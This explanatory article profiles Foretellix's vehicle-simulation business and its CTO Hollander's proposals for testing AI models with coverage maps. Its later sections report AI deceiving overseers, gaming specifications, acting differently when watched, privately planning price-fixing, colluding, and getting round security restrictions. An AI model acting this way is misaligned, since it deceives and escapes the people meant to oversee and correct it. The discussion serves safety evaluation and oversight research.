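Radar is still the hardest sensor to simulate. Foretellix explains that radar signals bounce off guardrails and wet roads, creating "ghost" objects that move realistically and can confuse a car's tracking software. If Cosmos adds heavy rain to the camera video, engineers also have to add its effects to the lidar and radar data, or the sensor data will be inconsistent. Foretellix describes sensor simulation as early in its adoption, with only a minority of established carmakers using it beyond research projects.

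Foretellix calls the Cosmos output "hyper-realistic", but video that convinces a person may still affect a driving system differently from real footage. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, describes a more useful check, in which engineers rerun a real drive in simulation with the same vehicle build, software version and sensor inputs. Any difference between the real and simulated drives measures the simulator's error. The paper recommends measuring this error throughout a project, since both the simulator and the driving software change, and accounting for it in any safety claim.

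This check works best for a faithful reconstruction of a recorded drive. Once Cosmos has added snow, or an engineer has inserted another car, no real drive matches the simulation. Developers can compare artificial snow with real snow recorded elsewhere, but then it is harder to tell whether a difference comes from the simulator or from the road and traffic. Foretellix gave no measurement of realism for its right-of-way example.

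Even realistic data would not establish a failure rate, because the 6,000 junction variants were deliberately dangerous. One example target in the NVIDIA framework is no more than one dangerous conflict in every 20,000 hours. Demonstrating that would take about 60,000 hours without such a conflict, in the mix of conditions that customers meet.

### From safety testing to "Physical AI"

In 2023, Foretellix described itself as a provider of "safety-driven verification and validation solutions". By May 2025 it was selling "data-automation for AI-powered autonomy", and by October a "Physical AI toolchain". NVIDIA also uses the term "physical AI" for AI systems that act in the physical world, such as self-driving cars and robots.

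The change makes technical sense. When engineers find a fault in hand-written driving software, they can correct the code, but they often have to retrain a neural network on more examples. A tool that can generate the missing situation for a test can also generate it for training, so Foretellix can use the same scenarios for both.

The collaboration with NVIDIA complicates Foretellix's claim to independence. In *NVIDIA Alpamayo 2 Super Raises the Bar for Autonomous Driving*, Foretellix offers an "independent validation platform" for driving systems built on an NVIDIA model, but NVIDIA invests in Foretellix and supplies much of the simulation. A developer that buys both training data and tests from Foretellix may also get the same gaps in both, such as a kind of road user missing from the scenario library.

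NVIDIA could also become a competitor. Its Halos framework covers much of the same work as Foretellix, including searching recorded drives for gaps, varying scenarios and scoring the results, although Topan and colleagues invite partners to supply individual components. In *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI*, NVIDIA also offers developers safety evaluation through simulation and road testing.

Foretellix expects regulation to increase demand for its original business. The company says a United Nations regulation due to take effect in January 2027 will require manufacturers to demonstrate coverage of the operational design domain, using measurable targets and evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Coverage reports would then be useful outside a developer's own engineering team.

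### The May 2025 savings claims

Foretellix (2025) promised to halve development time and save hundreds of millions of dollars. It also claimed a tenfold increase in the efficiency of reaching "an optimal level of operational safety", but did not define the efficiency or the level.

Some savings are plausible. For example, recorded data may become useless when a carmaker moves a sensor, whereas engineers can render a simulated scenario again from the new position. But Foretellix published no study, before-and-after figures or description of the project it was using for comparison. Also, only a developer with a very large budget could save hundreds of millions.

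The supporting material consisted of statements from customers and NVIDIA, an industry award for the combined simulation technology, and a comment from Huw Davies, a senior lecturer at Coventry University. Davies said varied, high-quality synthetic data was key to generating reliable test scenarios. His comment supports the general approach but not the figures, which remain marketing claims.

### The January 2026 layoff

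On 8 January 2026, CTech's *Foretellix lays off about 18% of its workforce* reported that the company was dismissing 29 employees in Israel and elsewhere. Foretellix called the layoffs an efficiency measure driven "among other things, by the growing adoption of AI tools". It said they followed another year of significant growth and important deals, including the NVIDIA collaboration.

Based on the percentage, Foretellix had about 160 employees before the layoff and 130 after it. It had employed about 60 people in August 2020 and 180 in December 2023, so its staff had already shrunk by about 20. AI tools may have reduced the need for some jobs, but the company may also have wanted to conserve cash, since it had announced no new investment for two years. It gave no revenue figures to support its statement about growth.

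CTech had published no later story about a funding round, sale or further layoff at Foretellix by November 2026.

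## How Hollander has explained the safety mission, from cars to AI models

In March 2018, less than two weeks after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Hollander gave an interview about Foretellix's first funding. "Unfortunately, you could never fix all the possible software flaws," he told Ravet. He expected deadly accidents to continue after automated cars reached the market, though far fewer than human drivers cause. Some would be unavoidable, as when a person jumps in front of a moving car, and computer failures would cause others.

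### How many deaths are acceptable

Hollander made the argument at length in his post about the crash on the Foretellix blog. Once automated cars are convincingly safer than some threshold, he wrote, society has a moral duty to put them on the road, because waiting costs lives. He then worked out what that would mean. About 100 people die on American roads every day. If automated cars drove a tenth of all miles and were ten times safer than people, they would still kill about one person a day:

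100 × 10% × 10% = 1.

Human drivers would cover the other 90% of the miles and kill about 90 people a day, so total deaths would fall from 100 a day to 91. Hollander had made a similar calculation in a 2016 Foretellix post, after a Tesla driver died while using Autopilot. He predicted that some faults specific to automated cars would remain even when the cars were 100 times safer than people, and wrote that it would be "immoral to wait until then".

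Nobody can name the nine people a day who would survive, but the one who died would be in the news. Hollander expected the press and the courts to examine each such death far more closely than an ordinary crash. He wanted a system that would punish negligent manufacturers without turning every accident into a billion-dollar lawsuit, and he thought open verification could do this. After a crash during a left turn in fog, for example, anyone could look up how thoroughly the manufacturer had tested left turns in fog and how the car had performed in other bad weather.

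Such a record would help a judge decide whether the manufacturer had been careless, but it would not show that the car had passed the safety threshold, on which the moral argument depends. The public would need to see how the car compared with human drivers on the same roads and in the same weather. Hollander wanted the system to include a rough estimate of deaths per mile, even though this is difficult to calculate.

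People would also need a reason to believe the manufacturer, which usually chooses and runs the tests. Robohub's *Uber's fatal crash*, a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, adds that developers must candidly admit their failures and repair the harm. The test results would also have to apply to the car as it was set up on the street. Hollander mentioned a rumour that Uber had switched off the car's lidar for a test. If so, a perfect record with the lidar on would have been irrelevant.

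Even good evidence of fewer deaths may not be enough to win public trust. Schneier (2025), in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, observes that people treat deaths caused by computers differently from deaths caused by human drivers, although he expects this to change with experience. According to the Stanford commentary, few people use Autopilot but almost everyone is a pedestrian. Hollander's calculation counts deaths but leaves out whether the people who died had agreed to take the risk. Open verification seems necessary for public trust, but Hollander gave little reason to think it would be sufficient.

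### The tsunami and the wheelchair

Hollander took his tsunami example from Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars. Templeton had seen a video of a driver in Japan turning his car around in front of the wave with less than a second to spare, and asked whether an automated car would do the same. A car that stops whenever it meets something strange would not turn around. Hollander admitted that tsunamis were not on his list of hazards until he read Templeton's post.

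His other favourite example is a real incident in which a delivery robot stood still at the edge of a crossing and blocked a woman in a wheelchair from reaching the pavement. Probably nobody had thought that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe.

Both are spec bugs, which Hollander defined in an October 2025 talk as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". The robot may have done exactly what its designers specified, and if so, it would have passed a test against the specification. Both examples share the unstated assumption that stopping is safe. Hollander suggested that an engineer who generalised from the robot might, with luck, think of the tsunami too.

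Hollander first set out the idea at length in Foretellix's *It's the spec bugs that kill you* (2015), which opens by claiming that most bugs that kill people are spec bugs. The post gives examples but no count of fatal bugs by type, and in 2026 he based the claim on his own experience.

Hollander looks for spec bugs mainly by mixing many risk dimensions, such as weather, road layout, equipment faults, the behaviour of other drivers and the traffic rules of different countries. He recommends varying many of them at once, even if the tests explore none of them deeply. Random testing makes this practical. For example, seven dimensions with five values each make 78,125 complete combinations, but 200 random runs would include nearly every pair of values and about 80% of the three-way combinations, and 1,000 runs would include nearly all of the three-way ones. Hollander's example of a bug that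 needs such a mixture is a collision between a Cruise robotaxi and a fire engine that was on the wrong side of the road and running a red light.

Even when a test produces the right combination, a checker still has to detect that something went wrong. A robot that stands still hits nobody, so a collision checker would pass it. The engineers would need another checker for whether people around the robot can still get where they are going, and they are unlikely to write one if they assume that standing still is safe.

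Hollander's partial answer in 2015 was to collect hazard patterns that recur in very different systems, an idea he took from the software researcher Michael Jackson. In one of Jackson's cases, an American soldier in Afghanistan entered the coordinates for an air strike, changed the battery in the targeting device and pressed "Fire". The battery change had reset the coordinates to the device's own position, and the strike killed the soldier and three comrades. An engineer who knows the case can check which settings any other machine loses when it restarts.

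Spec bugs are harder to avoid in newer driving systems. Developers of an end-to-end system often begin with little more than an instruction to imitate good human drivers but be safer. The scenarios and checkers they add later effectively become the specification. Hollander thinks developers of general AI models are in much the same position.

### From "friendly AI" to a "machine-for-X"

Hollander first wrote about the dangers of advanced AI in July 2015, in Foretellix's *Verifying friendly AI*. "Friendly AI" was an early name for what researchers now call alignment, which means making an AI system do what people intend. His example was a spec bug on a much larger scale, in which someone asks an AI to eliminate cancer, then has to add that it must not do so by killing everybody, and then that it must not put everybody in suspended animation either.

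Hollander thought verification engineers might have a moral duty to help, but planned to do "not much" himself. He assumed that the solution would have to come mostly from mathematical proof, and said he lacked the mathematics for that. He thought testing cars and robots would contribute a little, because a household robot also has to choose between two bad outcomes.

Ten years later, Hollander changed his mind about his own role in AI safety. In Foretellix's *Changing the focus of this blog to AI safety* (2025), he wrote that he had expected the problem to be decades away, but that many experts now predicted it would come much sooner. He moved his posts about vehicle testing, which he called "my day job", to the company's main blog.

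Two days later he introduced a 26-page paper in Foretellix's *The V&V method* (2025). It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability or more across most tasks. It proposes that people tell an AGI to build and verify a "machine-for-X", such as an automated car or a system for curing cancer, instead of telling it to do task X itself. The machine would be separate from the AGI and could not radically improve itself. AI systems and humans would test it in simulation and assemble a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it is safe enough. Humans would decide whether to use it, and every new version would go through the same process.

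The proposal gives people something limited to inspect, which is easier than judging an AGI's every action. But the AGI still has to follow the process and accept a human veto, and the AI agents that design and check the machine must not collude. Hollander lists these as unsolved prerequisites, and they are a large part of the alignment problem. He also concedes that some requests do not correspond to a machine.

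Several readers asked how the method could be practical if Hollander had no solution for scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its overseers. Hollander (2025) replied that scheming could in theory break any method of oversight. He argued that his method would still catch many milder tricks, and that a scheming AI would always risk exposure because people could easily request new simulations and inspect the logs. This is a reasonable case for using the method as an extra layer of protection, provided the AI has not tampered with the simulator or the logs.

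In the October 2025 talk, Hollander was more specific about which AI problems finding bugs could fix. He claimed that a system able to find bugs repeatedly, including spec bugs, could mostly fix specification gaming, in which an AI follows the letter of its instructions but misses the point. His examples included a program that learned to drive a boat in circles instead of finishing a race and a robot that appeared to grasp an object by blocking the camera's view. He did not claim that the system could fix strategic deception, in which an AI pursues a hidden goal and adapts its behaviour to the tests.

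The claim about specification gaming depends on training. Hollander expects that if developers keep penalising bad shortcuts, the AI will often learn to avoid such shortcuts in general, but he presented no experiment showing how often this happens.

### A coverage map for model behaviour

His 2026 posts apply coverage-driven verification to the AI models that companies are training now. They start from research by the AI company Anthropic on its model Claude. In Hollander's summary on the Foretellix blog, showing Claude examples of good behaviour barely helped, but training it on documents about its principles and stories about AI characters who applied them cut misaligned behaviour to a third or less.

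Hollander proposed using a coverage map to decide which stories to write and which situations to test. The map's dimensions might include the kind of temptation the model faces, the role it is playing and how serious the consequences are. He gave three invented entries:

| Temptation | Role of the AI | Coverage | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Chief executive | 23% | 0.5% |
| Self-preservation | Assistant | 100% | 1.1% |
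| Reputation | Researcher | 95% | 5.2% |

Coverage here compares the number of tests with the number planned. The AI chief executive has the lowest failure rate, but also by far the fewest tests. If 1,000 tests were planned for each row, the chief executive failed about once in 230 tests. An AI with a true failure rate of 2% would do that well about one time in 18, so the chief executive could easily be worse than the assistant. Without the coverage column, developers might conclude that the chief executive was the safest of the three.

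If a test then showed the AI chief executive quietly agreeing on prices with a competitor, Hollander would first run many variations of the situation to find out how far the problem extends. If the map already included price-fixing, the training didn't cover it well enough. If nobody had thought of price-fixing, the failure is a spec bug, and the developers add it to the map. In both cases they write new stories about the whole area, because stories about the one failed test might teach the model to avoid only that failure. In Foretellix's July post on misalignment and bugs, Hollander cites a similar case from an Anthropic report, in which a model refused in writing to fix prices while privately planning to match the cartel.

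The same post shows how testing combinations of two dimensions can reveal that a model has learned the wrong rule. For example, a medical AI whose severe training cases nearly always had a doctor present could learn to be careful when a doctor is watching, rather than when the patient is very ill, as the developers intended. Both rules give the same answers in most tests, but a severe case with no doctor present would show which one the AI had learned.

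A map for an AI chief executive would be far harder to draw than one for a cut-in, because a restaurant and a chain of vending machines present different temptations and each can be run with many strategies. Hollander calls this growth in the number of dimensions "perhaps the hardest problem". He suggests separate maps for different kinds of business, or a map organised by kinds of harm, but has not settled on either.

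### Back to a sound checkpoint

In July and August 2026, Hollander responded to incidents in which AI models, mainly OpenAI's, had ignored instructions or got around security restrictions, sometimes without anyone noticing for months.

His most concrete evidence is a count he made of the tests OpenAI had published for its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. According to Foretellix's *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* (2026), the general rule about whose instructions take priority had 47 test prompts. There were none for the clause on when users implicitly give authority to a tool's output, or for the clauses on asking before an irreversible action. The count shows how a coverage map can reveal possible gaps before anyone runs a new test, though the real gap may be smaller because OpenAI says it tests such behaviour with internal evaluations.

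Foretellix's *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"* (2026) is named after an open letter about slowing the development of the most capable models. In the piece, Hollander describes a "rewind-fix-check loop". Developers go back to a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved earlier in training) that they believe is sound. They train it on a few stories for every part of the map, test it, and add training where it does badly.

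The developers next train the model with reinforcement learning on long tasks, which rewards it for succeeding and may weaken what it learned from the stories. They then test every part of the map again. If they cannot repair a new problem in the finished model, they have to return to the copy saved before reinforcement learning, fix that, and repeat the long training. Finally, they either release the model or hold it back.

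Hollander acknowledges that AI companies already find failures, retrain and test again. He thinks the explicit map is new, because it turns each failure into new dimensions and checkers and records what nobody has tested. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, he also recommended copying how chip and vehicle companies decide on a release. These companies often have a verification team larger than the design team, and top management reviews the verification team's evidence before choosing whether to release, wait or release a reduced version.

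The weak point of the loop is the sound checkpoint. A copy may have passed every test only because no checker for its fault existed yet. To address this, Hollander proposes testing thoroughly throughout training and running new checkers on old copies. He wants developers to use one map for both training and testing, so both may have the same gaps, as with Foretellix's vehicle tools.

He doesn't estimate what the loop would cost, but he suggests ways to reduce the cost, such as dividing training into shorter phases or trying a correction as a small, removable addition to the model before retraining the whole model.

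### Where the analogy with cars breaks down

Hollander calls the coverage proposal "a methodology import argument, not a result" in the version he posted for readers interested in effective altruism. He is confident about the method's record with vehicles, but describes applying it to AI as reasoning by analogy. None of the posts includes an example of a model that became safer because developers used a coverage map.

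The analogy with cars is closest when a mostly well-behaved model fails in unusual situations. It is weakest for strategic deception because, unlike a car, a deceptive model might behave well whenever it recognises a test. Hollander compares this with computer security, where a failure rate of one in a million gives little protection if an attacker can find that one case and use it every time. In July 2026 he wrote that he was "fairly confident" about the bug-like failures and "much less confident" about deception, which he thinks may account for most of the risk.

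He still sees some use for testing there. When testers stop finding new bugs, the remaining risk may be acceptable, the tests may have a blind spot, or the model may be deceiving them. Removing the ordinary bugs makes it easier to tell which explanation is right. Testers could also search older checkpoints for a growing difference between how the model behaves when watched and unwatched, since he believes deception has to develop gradually. This search might miss a model that first works out during a task that it would benefit from deceiving its testers.

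### The objection from good character

A reader of the coverage proposal, whom Hollander addresses as David, thought it would add little to an approach like Anthropic's, which relies on giving the model a good character. David wrote that more rounds of testing and training should not make a model more ethical, just as we do not expect more experienced chief executives to be more ethical. He accepted that coverage could help detect whether later reinforcement learning had damaged the model's character.

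Hollander agreed about experience and replied that the purpose was to find where the character training had held and where it had silently failed. He also argued that good character needs coverage more than a list of rules does, because an instruction to be good does not explicitly address price-fixing and leaves more situations unspecified.

This is a convincing defence of testing but a less convincing case for repair, because the model might learn only a collection of local rules from new stories written for every weak spot. Hollander advises writing broad stories to prevent this, but only an experiment could show whether that works. Somebody also has to decide what a person of good character would do in each test before a checker can grade it, which brings back some of the explicit rules the approach was supposed to avoid.

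### Hollander's writing and Foretellix's business

Foretellix does not appear to sell a product for testing general AI models. Its product page offers Foretify only for automated driving. Hollander publishes the alignment posts on the "Foretellix CTO Blog", but in July 2026 he wrote that the views in them were "mine alone", so the proposals are best read as his rather than Foretellix's. Binyamini's only visible part in them was reviewing a draft of the 2015 post.

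Hollander nevertheless has a commercial interest in the method. In Foretellix's *AI, Autonomy, V&V and Abstractions*, he describes nearly the same loop for vehicles, and Foretellix sells tools for that work. If AI companies adopted the method, Foretellix could offer them relevant software and expertise, and its existing approach would gain prestige.

Carmakers pay for expensive testing partly because a bad crash can bring an investigation, bankruptcy or prison, and Hollander sees no equivalent pressure on AI developers. He suggests making a company liable for what its AI agents do, so that it would need a coverage map to show a court or an insurer that it had taken reasonable care. He says liability is far from his expertise and has asked specialists in AI governance for help.
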